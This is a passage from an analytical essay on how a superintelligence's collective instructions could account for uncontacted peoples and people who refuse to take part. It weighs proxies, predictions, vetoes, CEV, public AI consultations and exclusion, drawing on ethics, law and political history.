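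Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, distinguish simulations that flatten the differences between countries from those that exaggerate them into caricature. Standard accuracy measures can miss both errors because they check each country separately. According to *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), which used the European Social Survey, simulated respondents reflect assumptions about a country rather than what individuals in it think. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found that tuning models on survey data can erase differences between cultures, and warns that simulations should never replace engagement with real communities.

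Some researchers are more hopeful about isolated communities. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) suggests that models trained on relevant text could simulate members of these communities, allowing studies that would otherwise be impossible. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, tried something close to this with six small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Yanomami of Brazil and Venezuela. They searched Google for what characterises each tribe and had a model turn the text of the pages they found into a cultural profile. They then told ChatGPT 3.5 to answer as a representative member of each society and had it play economic games, repeating each task 100 times.

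In one of them, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. The simulated Yanomami proposed more self-interested splits than the other simulated peoples, but they often rejected low offers. The researchers' summary describes the real Yanomami as valuing equitable distribution. Nobody has run these games with Yanomami people, so nobody can say whether the simulation was right. For the societies with human data, the researchers claim that the simulated results qualitatively resemble the real ones, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such work, lists no stricter check. Some Yanomami groups are uncontacted, and for them a profile assembled from web pages can contain only what outsiders have written about their relatives.

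*Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra, 2026) is a more controlled follow-up involving two of the same researchers. The team started from a survey that scores countries on six traits, such as trust and patience. They kept only whether each score was positive or negative, and trained a version of a language model for each country to match. The United States is positive on all six traits and Mexico negative on all six, so their models learned from the same 658 scenarios with every preferred answer reversed. Across a panel of 16 countries, the trust shown in the models' answers to new questions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the original trust scores. The study did not resolve whether the models agreed with the answers of real people in those countries.

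So a model can accurately reproduce what researchers tell it about a people without resembling that people. Researchers don't have even six plus or minus signs to give a model about the Sentinelese.

### No survey, no diary and no shared language

Medicine has proposals for predicting what patients who cannot speak for themselves would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. Their plan was to survey many people about which treatments they would want, record facts such as age, religion and education, and use the correlations to estimate the wishes of an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics.

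Critics complained that this judges patients by their demographic group. The personalised patient preference predictor, a later idea that remains a proposal, would instead fine-tune a language model on the patient's own digital footprint, such as social media posts, as *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, its supporters concede that some of their critics' objections have weight but deny that these are reasons not to develop it.

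The first predictor needs a survey of similar people and the second needs a record of the patient, but uncontacted peoples have neither. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that even written advance directives often fail to cover the situation that arises. A record of a people driving visitors away shows little about their preferences on anything other than contact. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably, so a model of what someone wants now may be wrong about what that person will want later.

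Even a direct answer can be hard to interpret. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people took it to mean claims with sources, others expert opinion, and others unpopular views. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers by the values they expressed agreed only moderately, even though the respondents had written about 40 words each, in English, on exactly the question being studied. No outsider speaks Sentinelese, so outsiders could not currently understand even a recording of the islanders discussing the matter.

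A superintelligence could overcome some of this by learning the language, watching how people live, and inferring what they value from what they do. Yudkowsky suggests that it might work from a complete readout of Fred's brain, in which case the lack of documents would hardly matter. But the AI would have to scan people who shoot arrows at helicopters, and scanning them would be closer contact than any missionary has had.

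If the AI respects these peoples' isolation, it has to predict their views from what humans have in common, what neighbours and former members report, and what anyone can see from a distance. It could estimate its error by predicting the answers of recently contacted people who agreed to take part, using only what outsiders knew before contact, and then asking them. This test would be imperfect because contact may have changed their minds. For now, the evidence supports short extrapolations about basic needs and very little else.

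### Refusing to be modelled

Refusers often leave plenty of evidence of their views. A good model of Taiaiake Alfred, built from his public statements, would probably predict that he would stay out of a world vote on AI. But CEV treats a person's present decision as only one input, and what a better-informed version of that person would want can override it. The AI might therefore conclude that Alfred would take part after enough reflection, and count him.

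Yudkowsky rejects this reasoning when one human applies it to another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. He holds this view because he thinks people are bad at extrapolating one another's volition and too fond of meddling in someone else's life for that person's own good. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI, which might have neither fault. But an AI without these faults would still not satisfy a refuser, who objects even to correct guesses.

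Whether a prediction overrides a refusal depends on what the person is refusing. A Jehovah's Witness who fears sharing responsibility for what a winner does may have a clear conscience if an AI counts him without asking, because he has done nothing. An anarchist who thinks turnout makes governments look legitimate has a stronger objection, because predicting everyone's views would in effect produce a turnout of 100%. For the Haudenosaunee, being counted this way would repeat on a world scale what the United States did in 1924, when it made them citizens without their consent.

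The method of prediction may matter as well. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* discusses two views of what respecting someone's autonomy requires. On one, the prediction only has to be correct. On the other, it must also rest on information that the person would not reject as inappropriate. The article argues that personal records meet this condition better than demographic averages do. That is plausible for a patient who never objected to the prediction, but a refuser might find the use of personal records more objectionable. She may not care that a statistician has a rough idea of how women her age think, yet resent an AI that reads her letters to work out the answer she declined to give.

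A refuser cannot reasonably object to every prediction, though. A host who remembers that a guest hates onions is predicting what the guest wants, and nobody minds. An AI could hardly avoid harming refusers without some idea of what would harm them. A refuser's objection is strongest when the AI records its prediction as her contribution to the collective instructions, because that overrides her decision not to contribute.

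CEV has two safeguards that seem to help. If the AI learns to predict humans and then finds that they would not want a mere machine to predict them, Yudkowsky says the attempt should fail early, visibly and harmlessly. If people's extrapolated wish is that nobody act on their extrapolated wishes, the AI should replace itself with something they do want, or shut down in an orderly way.

Both are valuable and unusual, since few plans for governing the world let humanity refuse. But both depend on what humanity as a whole would want. If 8 billion people are content for the AI to predict them and Alfred is not, the condition is not met and the AI continues. The AI would also have to predict everyone before it could discover that they objected to being predicted, so even a successful objection would come too late to prevent it.

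Yudkowsky lets the programmers refuse to go ahead with CEV but does not give the same choice to the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates.

One clause in CEV does apply to each person separately. It says that a wish should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", and Yudkowsky explains that the AI would ask whether Fred wants a particular desire included in his volition before asking what AI he wants. A refuser might try to use this clause to opt out by wanting none of her desires included, though it seems meant for something narrower, such as letting a man disown his hatred of a neighbour. Even if she could opt out this way, the AI would have to model her to learn that she wanted to, and she would then have no say in a result that still bound her.

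### One in a million

Suppose the AI solved all these problems and predicted every uncontacted person's view perfectly. If there are 10,000 of them among 8.2 billion people, they make up about 1.2 people in every million. If all 10,000 oppose a proposal and the AI decides by simple majority with equal votes, they can defeat it only if no more than about 50.00006% of everyone else votes yes, a margin of at most 10,000 votes.

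The chance of so close a result depends on how opinion is distributed. If every margin from unanimous support to unanimous opposition were equally likely, the 10,000 would change about one result in 1.6 million. If everyone else voted by tossing a coin, the typical margin would be only about 90,000 votes, and the 10,000 would change about 4% of results. But real people influence one another and respond to the same arguments, so their votes do not cancel out as evenly as coin tosses.

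Accuracy barely matters at this scale. A perfect predictor records 10,000 votes against. A predictor that is right 68% of the time, as relatives are when guessing what patients want, records 6,800 against and 3,200 in favour. One that gets everybody wrong records 10,000 in favour. The margin differs by 20,000 votes between the best and worst predictors, equivalent to about 0.0002% of humanity.

The extra weight that CEV gives to strong feelings would make little difference. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong 10% counters a weak 60%, so each member of the minority counts for about six people. At that rate, the 10,000 would count as 60,000, or about seven people in a million.

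The same arithmetic applies to Kahnawà:ke, which has about as many people. Alfred thought its share of the electorate in its Canadian electoral district was too small to be worth using, and its share of a world electorate would be some 70,000 times smaller.

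## Treating silence as a standing veto

A standing veto would avoid two weaknesses of proxies and predictions. Nobody would have to guess what the Tagaeri think, and 8 billion other people could not outvote them. Their silence would block an instruction to the AI until they agreed to it. The argument for such a veto runs:

1. Nobody may bind a person to a grave and irreversible change without that person's consent.
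2. Silence is not consent.
3. A person's silence therefore blocks any grave and irreversible change that would bind them.

The claim about silence holds for uncontacted peoples, who cannot consent to a proposal they don't know exists. The claim about binding people is too broad. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared that vaccination had wiped out smallpox. The eradication permanently changed the world for everyone, including the Sentinelese. Nobody asked them, but it is hard to believe that the vaccinators wronged them.

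One way to narrow the veto is to require consent only for harmful changes. But then someone has to judge what harms the silent, and that person is again a proxy applying the best-interests standard. A better rule is to require consent when nobody can be confident how a change will turn out for the people it binds. The vaccinators wouldn't need consent under this rule, but a superintelligence still would for much of what it might do. The rule is also easier for outsiders to apply, because they only have to recognise that they don't know how the change will turn out.

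Yudkowsky suspects that most people, on reflection, would want to keep a world in which others can sometimes affect them without their consent. Such a world might give everyone a reason to pay attention to where humanity is heading, "rather than holing up in a cave forever without fear". Uncontacted peoples who hide from loggers may not find this persuasive. He admits that the majority might instead fear its own tyranny and forbid even "the smallest touch", and he lets the majority decide.

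Even the repaired argument does not justify a veto over everything the AI does. It implies only that the AI may not bind people who are silent, so their silence blocks a change only if the AI cannot make it without binding them. For example, the AI could reorganise hospitals in Lagos without binding the Sentinelese, so their silence does not block that change.

### What a literal veto does

A literal standing veto has no such limit. Every member of the constituency must agree to every instruction, whatever it concerns, so one permanently silent group blocks them all. If 8.2 billion people told the AI to cure malaria, the instruction would fail because about 50 people on North Sentinel Island had not replied. An instruction to keep poachers away from North Sentinel would fail for the same reason.

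Proxies who answered for the silent groups could make the veto less drastic. Suppose each of the 196 groups had a proxy with a 1% chance of objecting to a given instruction, and each proxy decided independently. The chance that none of them objects is 0.99 to the power 196, or about 14%. The result changes quickly if it takes more than one objection to block the instruction:

| Objections needed to block | Chance that the instruction passes |
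|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 5 | 95% |

Real proxies would probably not decide independently. If a single official answered for all 196 groups and had a 1% chance of objecting, the instruction would pass 99% of the time. If ten governments each gave one answer for all the groups on their territory, it would pass about 90% of the time.

Links between the groups can also make deadlock more likely. Suppose every plan for controlling the climate would dry out two of the 196 territories. Each group still has about a 1% chance of being one of the two, but every plan draws two objections, so a veto rule under which one objection is enough blocks them all. The 14% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a proxy veto would stop the AI.

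A literal veto also suits refusers badly. If Canada treated Taiaiake Alfred's decision not to vote as a veto, he would prevent Canadians from changing their own health policy, which would interfere in their affairs far more than voting would.

### The price of unanimity

Poland-Lithuania ran its parliament, the Sejm, on nearly this principle. Under the liberum veto, a single deputy's objection could end a session and cancel everything it had already passed. Historians usually date the veto's first use by one man to 1652, when Władysław Siciński objected to prolonging a session. Defenders of the veto thought it protected every nobleman's liberty against the king and the majority. Foreign powers found they could paralyse the country by bribing one deputy. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws.

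The Polish Sejm could get around the veto by meeting as a "confederation", which could decide by majority. The Sejm that abolished the veto in May 1791 was meeting in that form; otherwise, any deputy could have vetoed the abolition.

Some economists have nonetheless defended unanimity. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliament should vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes that would pay for it, and pass only what everyone accepted. As Thomas (2023) explains in *Knut Wicksell*, if a project is worth more than it costs, its cost can be divided so that everyone is better off, and so everyone can approve it. If no division wins everyone's approval, the project was not worth the money. Wicksell still accepted approximate unanimity as a reasonable alternative, and he worried that a minority with a veto would obstruct decisions.

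In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock weigh what other people's decisions will cost you under any voting rule against the cost of reaching agreement. According to their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, as more people have to agree, the first cost falls, reaching zero under unanimity because you would not willingly let others impose costs on you. The cost of reaching agreement rises, and the best rule has the lowest total. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they conclude that a rational person would always support unanimity if reaching agreement cost nothing.

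Requiring everyone's consent makes agreement very difficult, largely because of hold-outs. Each person's consent is worth as much as the whole project, so each has a reason to hide what they would settle for and demand more. Majority rule weakens this tactic because the others can replace a stubborn member with somebody else. Buchanan and Tullock argue that agreement becomes much easier as soon as a rule requires anything less than unanimity. They give the example of towns where 20% of the property owners in an area must object to block an exception to the zoning rules.

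Uncontacted peoples are not bargaining, so they would never hold out for gain, but nobody can compensate them either. If smoke from a factory bothers the neighbours, they can help pay for a device that removes it, and everyone can then agree. Wicksell's rule relies on such deals, and outsiders cannot make one with people who have gone into the forest to avoid them.

Their proxies could bargain, however. If the Brazilian government appointed the proxies for its 124 groups, it would hold 124 vetoes over the AI, each worth as much to the rest of the world as everything the AI could do. A president would very likely try to sell one eventually. Some people would also refuse insincerely, since anyone who wanted a payment could claim to object on principle.

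A standing veto might even endanger the people it is supposed to protect. It lasts until they agree, so anyone who wants to lift it has a reason to contact them. If the veto blocked a cure that billions of people were waiting for, they would have a reason to land on North Sentinel. A landing could start an epidemic, and if it killed everyone there, the veto would end too. This is conjecture, because no such veto exists, but loggers and oil companies have put these peoples at risk for much smaller rewards.

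### The default is not neutral

A standing veto lets the default continue without anyone's consent, even though changing it requires everyone's. This might be fair if the default left everyone as they were, but around 60 million people die every year, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure and others in wars it might prevent. Uncontacted peoples have not consented to the default either, and they could also lose from it. Survival International warns that nearly half of all uncontacted groups could disappear within ten years, which would be as grave and irreversible as anything an AI might do to them.

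In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg (2025) considers a related rule under which an AI may do only what leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. He argues that in a large enough population, every option, including inaction, leaves somebody worse off, so the rule permits nothing. A veto avoids this contradiction only by exempting inaction from the test.

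Even a working veto can preserve serious wrongs. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at what CEV would produce and answer only yes or no. The judge would have a veto but, unlike people whose silence is treated as a veto, could also approve the result.

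A veto also binds only the people who respect it. If a careful team waits for an answer from the Sentinelese while a careless one doesn't, the Sentinelese will end up living under the careless team's AI. In a comment on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg describes how a veto could rush a launch. He imagines that launching an AI requires a UN Security Council resolution, which any of five countries can veto. All five agree on a design but want more time to check it. If a new political movement is about to take power in one of them, the current governments have to launch now or risk losing the chance for good.

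The best reply to all this is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers driving to save five people from the tide. They may leave one person elsewhere to die if they have no time to save him too, but if he is trapped on the only road, they may not drive over him to reach the five. A defender of the veto can compare the silent to the person trapped on the road. Leaving the AI switched off lets people die whom it might have saved, but launching it could harm people who never agreed to it.

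This is a good reason not to sacrifice uncontacted peoples for everyone else's benefit. It does not support a veto over changes that would barely affect them, since the rescuers may drive past a man even if they splash him. The reason is also weaker if the veto stops people from helping themselves. A team that decides not to build an AI merely fails to rescue anyone, but a rule that keeps billions of people from using a cure they have asked for is more like holding back a lifeboat, which many philosophers would count as doing harm.

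### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous rights law has a more limited consent requirement. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted by the General Assembly in 2007, calls for indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent to certain state actions. "Free" means without coercion, "prior" means before the decision or the work begins, and "informed" means that the people know what they are agreeing to. A people gives or refuses consent as a whole, through its own institutions, so one dissenting member does not have a veto.

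The Declaration sets a stricter standard for some actions than for others. Article 10 forbids relocation without consent, and another article requires consent for storing hazardous materials on Indigenous land. For new laws and for projects such as mines, states must consult the people concerned "in order to obtain" their consent. This phrase can be read as allowing a state that consults in good faith to go ahead despite a refusal, or as forbidding it to, because a right to consent is worth little if the state can override a refusal.

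In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, argued that the Declaration gives no general power of veto, but that a serious, direct impact on a people's life or territory creates a strong presumption against going ahead without their consent. The Inter-American Court had already gone further in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* in 2007, requiring consent for large development projects with a major impact on Saramaka territory. Governments have been more reluctant. When Canada passed a law to implement the Declaration in 2021, its ministers insisted that consent was not a veto.

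Part of the argument is about the word "veto", which suggests a power to block other people's business for any reason, whereas many Indigenous leaders are claiming authority over their own land. If you refused to let an oil company drill under your house, people wouldn't normally say you had vetoed its plans.

Asking isolated peoples for consent would break their isolation, so some lawyers and campaigners treat the isolation as a refusal. A superintelligence that respected this refusal would keep machines off North Sentinel and mines out of the Yasuní forest. Even the strictest reading of the Declaration does not give a people power over what happens on land where they do not live and in matters that do not affect them.

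### Making no easier than yes

Yudkowsky's first draft of CEV made it easier to block an action than to approve one, but it did not give objectors a veto. The more specific an action's aim, the more agreement it needed. Steering humanity into one narrow future would take a great deal of agreement, while avoiding one narrow future would take little.

Yudkowsky illustrates the asymmetry with cheesecake. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will hugely value cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, if an AI had only a shaky prediction that a people would come to treasure the river they live beside, that would not justify building them a better river, but it might justify stopping anyone from damming the one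 they have.

Uncontacted peoples are so few that the asymmetry would not have kept them from being outvoted. By the end of the paper, Yudkowsky had also moved the rules from the starting design to a list of features that humanity might later choose for a pleasant world, because he feared they would make the first version of CEV too hard to replace. He writes that people will find it almost impossible to get rid of compromise if they have to compromise on how to do it. The rules could still appear at the start, but only if they did not make that version hard to replace in this way.

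Poland's experience supports his worry, since the Sejm that abolished the veto was one in which members couldn't use it. But his solution removes objectors' protection while the AI is deciding what rules everyone will live under. Whether they get it back depends on what the rest of humanity would want.

### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

Bargaining might protect minorities in another way. The Arbital article on CEV borrows a "parliamentary model" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Each person has a delegate who bargains on their behalf, and the delegates act as if a vote drawn at random would decide the outcome. If they reach no agreement, each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator. A majority cannot ignore the minority because anyone in the minority might win the draw.

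Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, found that this gives the most power to the people who want to do the most harm. Suppose 1% of humanity are spoilers who sincerely want everyone else to suffer. Suppose also that, for the other 99%, a world without the AI is worth 0, a good future is worth 1, and the hell the spoilers want is worth −100. If talks fail, the 99% have a 99% chance of the good future and a 1% chance of hell, so their expected value is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01. They would therefore rather give the spoilers the entire future in exchange for not being hurt.

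Even one spoiler in a million has the same leverage if the threatened hell is about a million times as bad as the good future is good. Cederborg argues that a clever enough AI could always devise a worse hell, so a tiny group of fanatics could make everyone else accept terrible punishments to avoid even worse ones. Yudkowsky agreed, in a note added to Arbital in 2023, that this was more than enough reason to abandon the random draw. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

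Bostrom originally designed the parliament for one person unsure which of several moral theories to follow. Cederborg points out that some people want to hurt each other, a problem that rarely arises between moral theories.

Without the random draw, a solid majority of 51% could do anything it liked to the other 49%, even if it cared only slightly about doing so. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war might deter such a majority, but a majority with a superintelligence on its side would not face that risk.

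A veto would protect people better than either arrangement. The table shows what happens to the other 99% in the example with 1% spoilers:

| If talks fail | Expected value for the 99% | What the spoilers can do |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen person decides | -0.01 | Threaten losses and take the entire future |
| The majority decides | +1 | Nothing, unless they join a majority |
| The AI does nothing, because anyone can veto | 0 | Block the gains or demand most of them |

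With a veto, a spoiler can keep everyone else from reaching the good future but cannot force a much worse one on them. That is an improvement, though one person can now block the good future, which previously took a group with a terrible threat. The improvement also depends on nothing bad happening without the AI. If a war or a rival AI would otherwise bring everyone down to minus 50, a spoiler can threaten to veto the AI and leave them with that outcome.

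### A veto over what happens to oneself

Under Cederborg's own, narrower remedy, the AI should ignore any preference about a particular person unless it counts as concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. The spoilers lose their leverage because their victims would never approve of the AI counting a wish to hurt them. Cederborg concludes that such an AI would no longer be doing what humanity as a group wants, and so would not be a version of CEV.

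*A necessary membrane formalism feature* explains why the rule controls what the AI wants and not just what it does. A clever AI that wants to hurt someone will probably find a way around any barrier people put up to protect them. India's five-kilometre zone around North Sentinel keeps out fishermen and YouTubers, but it wouldn't stop an AI that could alter the currents bringing fish to the reef.

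For uncontacted peoples, the weak point of Cederborg's rule is its exception for well-being. The missionaries who tried to settle the Waorani wanted to help them, and Walker and Hill propose controlled contact because they also want to help uncontacted peoples. The AI could count all these wishes without anyone's approval. The rule would exclude the wishes of people who hate the Sentinelese, but uncontacted peoples have often had as much to fear from people who wanted to improve their lives.

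The exception is needed for babies, because other people have to be able to want things for them. Yudkowsky worries that an infant's own extrapolated wishes might not include growing into an adult human, and that an AI which followed them alone would let the child turn into something else. But the Sentinelese are adults who have repeatedly driven visitors away, so the AI could drop the exception for them wherever their behaviour already shows what they want. It would then ignore every wish to contact them, however kind, until they approached outsiders themselves.

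This kind of veto also suits refusers. Alfred could use it to reject decisions about his own life without controlling what Canadians do among themselves. The Haudenosaunee could use a collective version for their own nations, much as the Two Row Wampum describes. Neither Alfred nor the Haudenosaunee would have to vote.

The rule does not cover side effects. An AI that controls the climate to save harvests in India could change the rain on the Sentinelese's island without having any preference about them. A veto that covered side effects would protect them, but it would let 50 people decide the weather for a billion people. Mainland farmers whose crops were failing could also claim that veto to block a decision to leave the climate alone.

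## Leaving people out: exclusion and exemption

The makers of an AI could also leave uncontacted peoples and refusers uncounted, and either bind them anyway (exclusion) or leave them alone (exemption). Exclusion happens even without a decision, whenever a public consultation about AI fails to reach some people.

### Whom the consultations missed

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 1,002 American adults propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They matched the sample to the country by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company's tools did not allow it. They also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or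 used it by March 2023, though the other 42% had not.

The researchers chose the rules using a score meant to protect minorities. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions, estimated how likely a member of each group was to agree with a statement, and multiplied the two figures. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.72 and just missed the cut-off of about 0.723. A statement that few members of one group agreed with would score badly however large the other group was. But the score included no figure for a group with nobody in the sample. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and a pass lowered the score as much as a disagreement, so anyone who passed because she objected to the exercise in effect voted no.

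The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a similar exercise for OpenAI in June 2023, also with 1,000 Americans. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) included people from several continents, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports six rounds of international discussion in 2025. The largest of these exercises is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for which an AI interviewed users of the company's chatbot, Claude. The interviews took one week, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*.

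| Exercise | Who took part | What a person needed |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 adults in the United States | Some familiarity with generative AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States | Ability to read English |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries | Access to an online research platform |
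| Anthropic, December 2025 | 80,508 people in 159 countries | To be a Claude user already |

The samples are small for the number of countries they cover. The Collective Intelligence Project told a reader that one round of the Global Dialogues had 1,000 participants from around 70 countries. That averages about 14 people per country. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring English introduced selection bias. Its researchers also chose the questions, and the company decided which of the participants' wishes to adopt. Yet when Anthropic surveyed Americans, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The Claude interviews had the widest reach, but people who refuse to use AI would have had to use it to take part.

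All the exercises since 2025 recruited people online. The UN agency for digital technologies estimates that 2 billion people are offline (ITU, 2026). In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Many offline people cannot afford the service or lack the skills to use it, and some presumably don't want it. Distance is not the main obstacle, since 97% of people live within range of at least a 3G mobile network.

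A random sample of 1,000 humans would include about 240 people who are offline, so leaving them all out is a serious distortion. Only about one in 800 such samples would include an uncontacted person, so pollsters can't be blamed when theirs doesn't. But these exercises exclude the Sentinelese entirely, whereas a fair lottery would give them a small chance of selection.

So far, being left out has harmed uncontacted peoples very little, because a chatbot's rules barely affect them and they are nearly exempt. A farmer in Malawi who has never been online is more exposed, since her bank or clinic may use an AI system shaped by other people's answers. If a superintelligence made decisions that affected people everywhere, the Sentinelese would be in the same position as the farmer.

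### Choosing only the wise

These consultations missed people because they lacked the money, time or translators to reach them. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2011, argues for leaving nearly everybody out on purpose. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of a small, distinguished group and apply the result to the whole world. The post suggests Nobel Prize winners, preferably excluding those who won the Peace Prize.

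Part of the case is practical. The post assumes that the programmers would need detailed recordings of people's brains before switching the AI on. Recording seven billion brains might be unaffordable, and some people "don't wish to comply with the procedure". Forcing them would mean overriding the political order of the whole world. CEV might then find too little agreement and shut itself down, and nobody would be keen to try again. The same failure with a few hundred laureates would waste only money and the laureates' time.

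Excluding refusers would spare them one of the things they object to, since nobody would scan them or predict their answers, but the result would still bind them.

The post also argues that a select group would probably give better results. It says laureates would probably be more decent than average, and similar enough that their wishes would conflict less and give the AI a clearer signal. It acknowledges that an "IQ-80 tribesman" might reach the same conclusions once he had learned enough, but treats starting with the laureates as a kind of insurance. It offers no evidence about the intelligence of tribal peoples. It also acknowledges that a small group could fall under the influence of one person or ideology.

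A commenter replied that laureates stand out mainly for being clever, and that CEV is already based on what everybody would want if they were cleverer. Another pointed out that the programmers could use volunteers or a random sample. A random sample would deal with the cost of scanning without ranking anyone, so the practical argument supports using a smaller group but not selecting the best people.

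Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of selection in 2004. He wrote that giving more weight to the wise and kind "smacks of disenfranchisement". He argued that somebody would have to define wisdom, and that programmers who did so would be taking over the world by proxy. If the best people were not good enough, the AI would have to extrapolate them further, in which case it might as well extrapolate everyone.

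Yudkowsky also asks what you would say if al-Qaeda's programmers were about to build the first superintelligence and sincerely wanted advice on how not to ruin the future. He thinks you would tell them to extrapolate all of humanity rather than just the men they considered wisest, and that you should then take your own advice. The 2011 post agrees that al-Qaeda should include everybody but sees no reason to follow the same rule. It judges that al-Qaeda's group would be worse than humanity as a whole and that Nobel laureates would be better. It calls disenfranchisement "a drop in the ocean" compared with the joy and suffering at stake.

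That judgement about al-Qaeda is surely correct, but every team trusts its own judgement, so a policy of picking the group you think best gives every team a reason to build the AI first. Yudkowsky wanted a starting point that people would have no motive to fight over. The size of the stakes doesn't settle the matter either, because the more the AI controls, the more a person stands to lose by being wrongly left out.

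His own commitment to counting everyone has a limit. If a check showed that CEV was about to go badly wrong, he would let the programmers try perhaps two other designs before giving up. One he mentions would extrapolate "an idealized generic human", which would count no actual person.

### Whether other people's concern is enough

People left out of the constituency might still be safe if the people in it care about them. A laureate does not want the Tagaeri to die, so an AI that follows the laureates' wishes would protect the Tagaeri without consulting them.

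Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues against relying on the people who are included to care about those left out. He imagines a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) that extrapolates only the volition of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI, and another that extrapolates only men's. In the second, women's interests would count only as far as men cared about them after long reflection. There is a real chance that men would not care as much as women could wish, and Moret thinks this is reason enough to include women directly if that option exists.

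Moret uses the comparison to argue for including animals and possible future digital minds in CEV. Some people think this is unnecessary because humans who reflected properly would look after animals anyway. Moret answers that people care most about those who are close and similar to them, and he cites factory farming as evidence of how they treat the rest. He expects excluded humans to do better than excluded animals. This probably applies to uncontacted peoples too, although few humans are more distant from the average voter.

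His argument is strong for large groups, such as women or the 2 billion people who are offline, because adding them would change what the AI did. Adding uncontacted peoples directly would change almost nothing, because there are so few of them. If 1% of humanity cares what happens to them, that is 82 million people, or 8,200 sympathisers for each uncontacted person. In a simple count, sympathisers can do far more for these peoples than their own votes can.

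Sympathisers may want the wrong thing, however. The 82 million might include people who want to leave the Sentinelese alone, people who want to vaccinate them, and people like John Allen Chau who want to save their souls, all out of concern for them. Sympathy can also fade, or give way when the land turns out to contain something valuable. So neither a vote of their own nor other people's concern gives uncontacted peoples much security, and whether the results bind them matters more.

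### Nozick's independents

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a territory with no government, where people pay private agencies to protect their rights. One agency comes to dominate, but a few "independents" decline to join it and go on enforcing their own rights. Nozick remarks that this could have happened in America if settlers had not forced native people off their land and some of those people had chosen to stay outside settler society.

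An independent who thinks a client of the agency has robbed him may punish the wrong person, or punish the right one too harshly. Nozick argues that the agency may therefore stop independents from using unreliable procedures against its clients. But this leaves an independent unable to defend himself against those clients, although he has not harmed anyone and might never have done so. The clients gain security by disadvantaging him, so they owe him compensation. Nozick thinks the cheapest way to compensate him is usually for the agency to protect him against its clients.

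The agency owes the independent only enough to remove the disadvantage, and it can take into account what he would have spent on protecting himself. It does not have to defend him against other independents, and it has no right to interfere when they settle their own disputes. Nozick expects these gaps in protection to persuade most people to join the agency.

Suppose a superintelligence stops Kahnawà:ke's police from arresting a reckless driver from Montreal because it considers their procedures unreliable. On Nozick's account, the AI would have to protect Kahnawà:ke from reckless drivers, and nobody there would have to vote or pledge allegiance in return. This at least partly answers the charge that refusers are free-riding, since the protection compensates them for a power they have lost.

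Some refusers may not want compensation. In 1980 the United States Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the taking of the Black Hills. The Sioux have left the money untouched because accepting it would look like agreeing to a sale. A refuser offered the AI's protection as compensation could reasonably say that she has already turned that protection down.

Another difficulty is that the dominant agency decides whose procedures are reliable. In Nozick's theory, it has no special right to do this, only the power to enforce its decisions. A superintelligence would probably judge every human court and council unreliable compared with itself. If that were enough to justify a ban, independents could use their own procedures only in dealings with each other.

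### North Sentinel as a model

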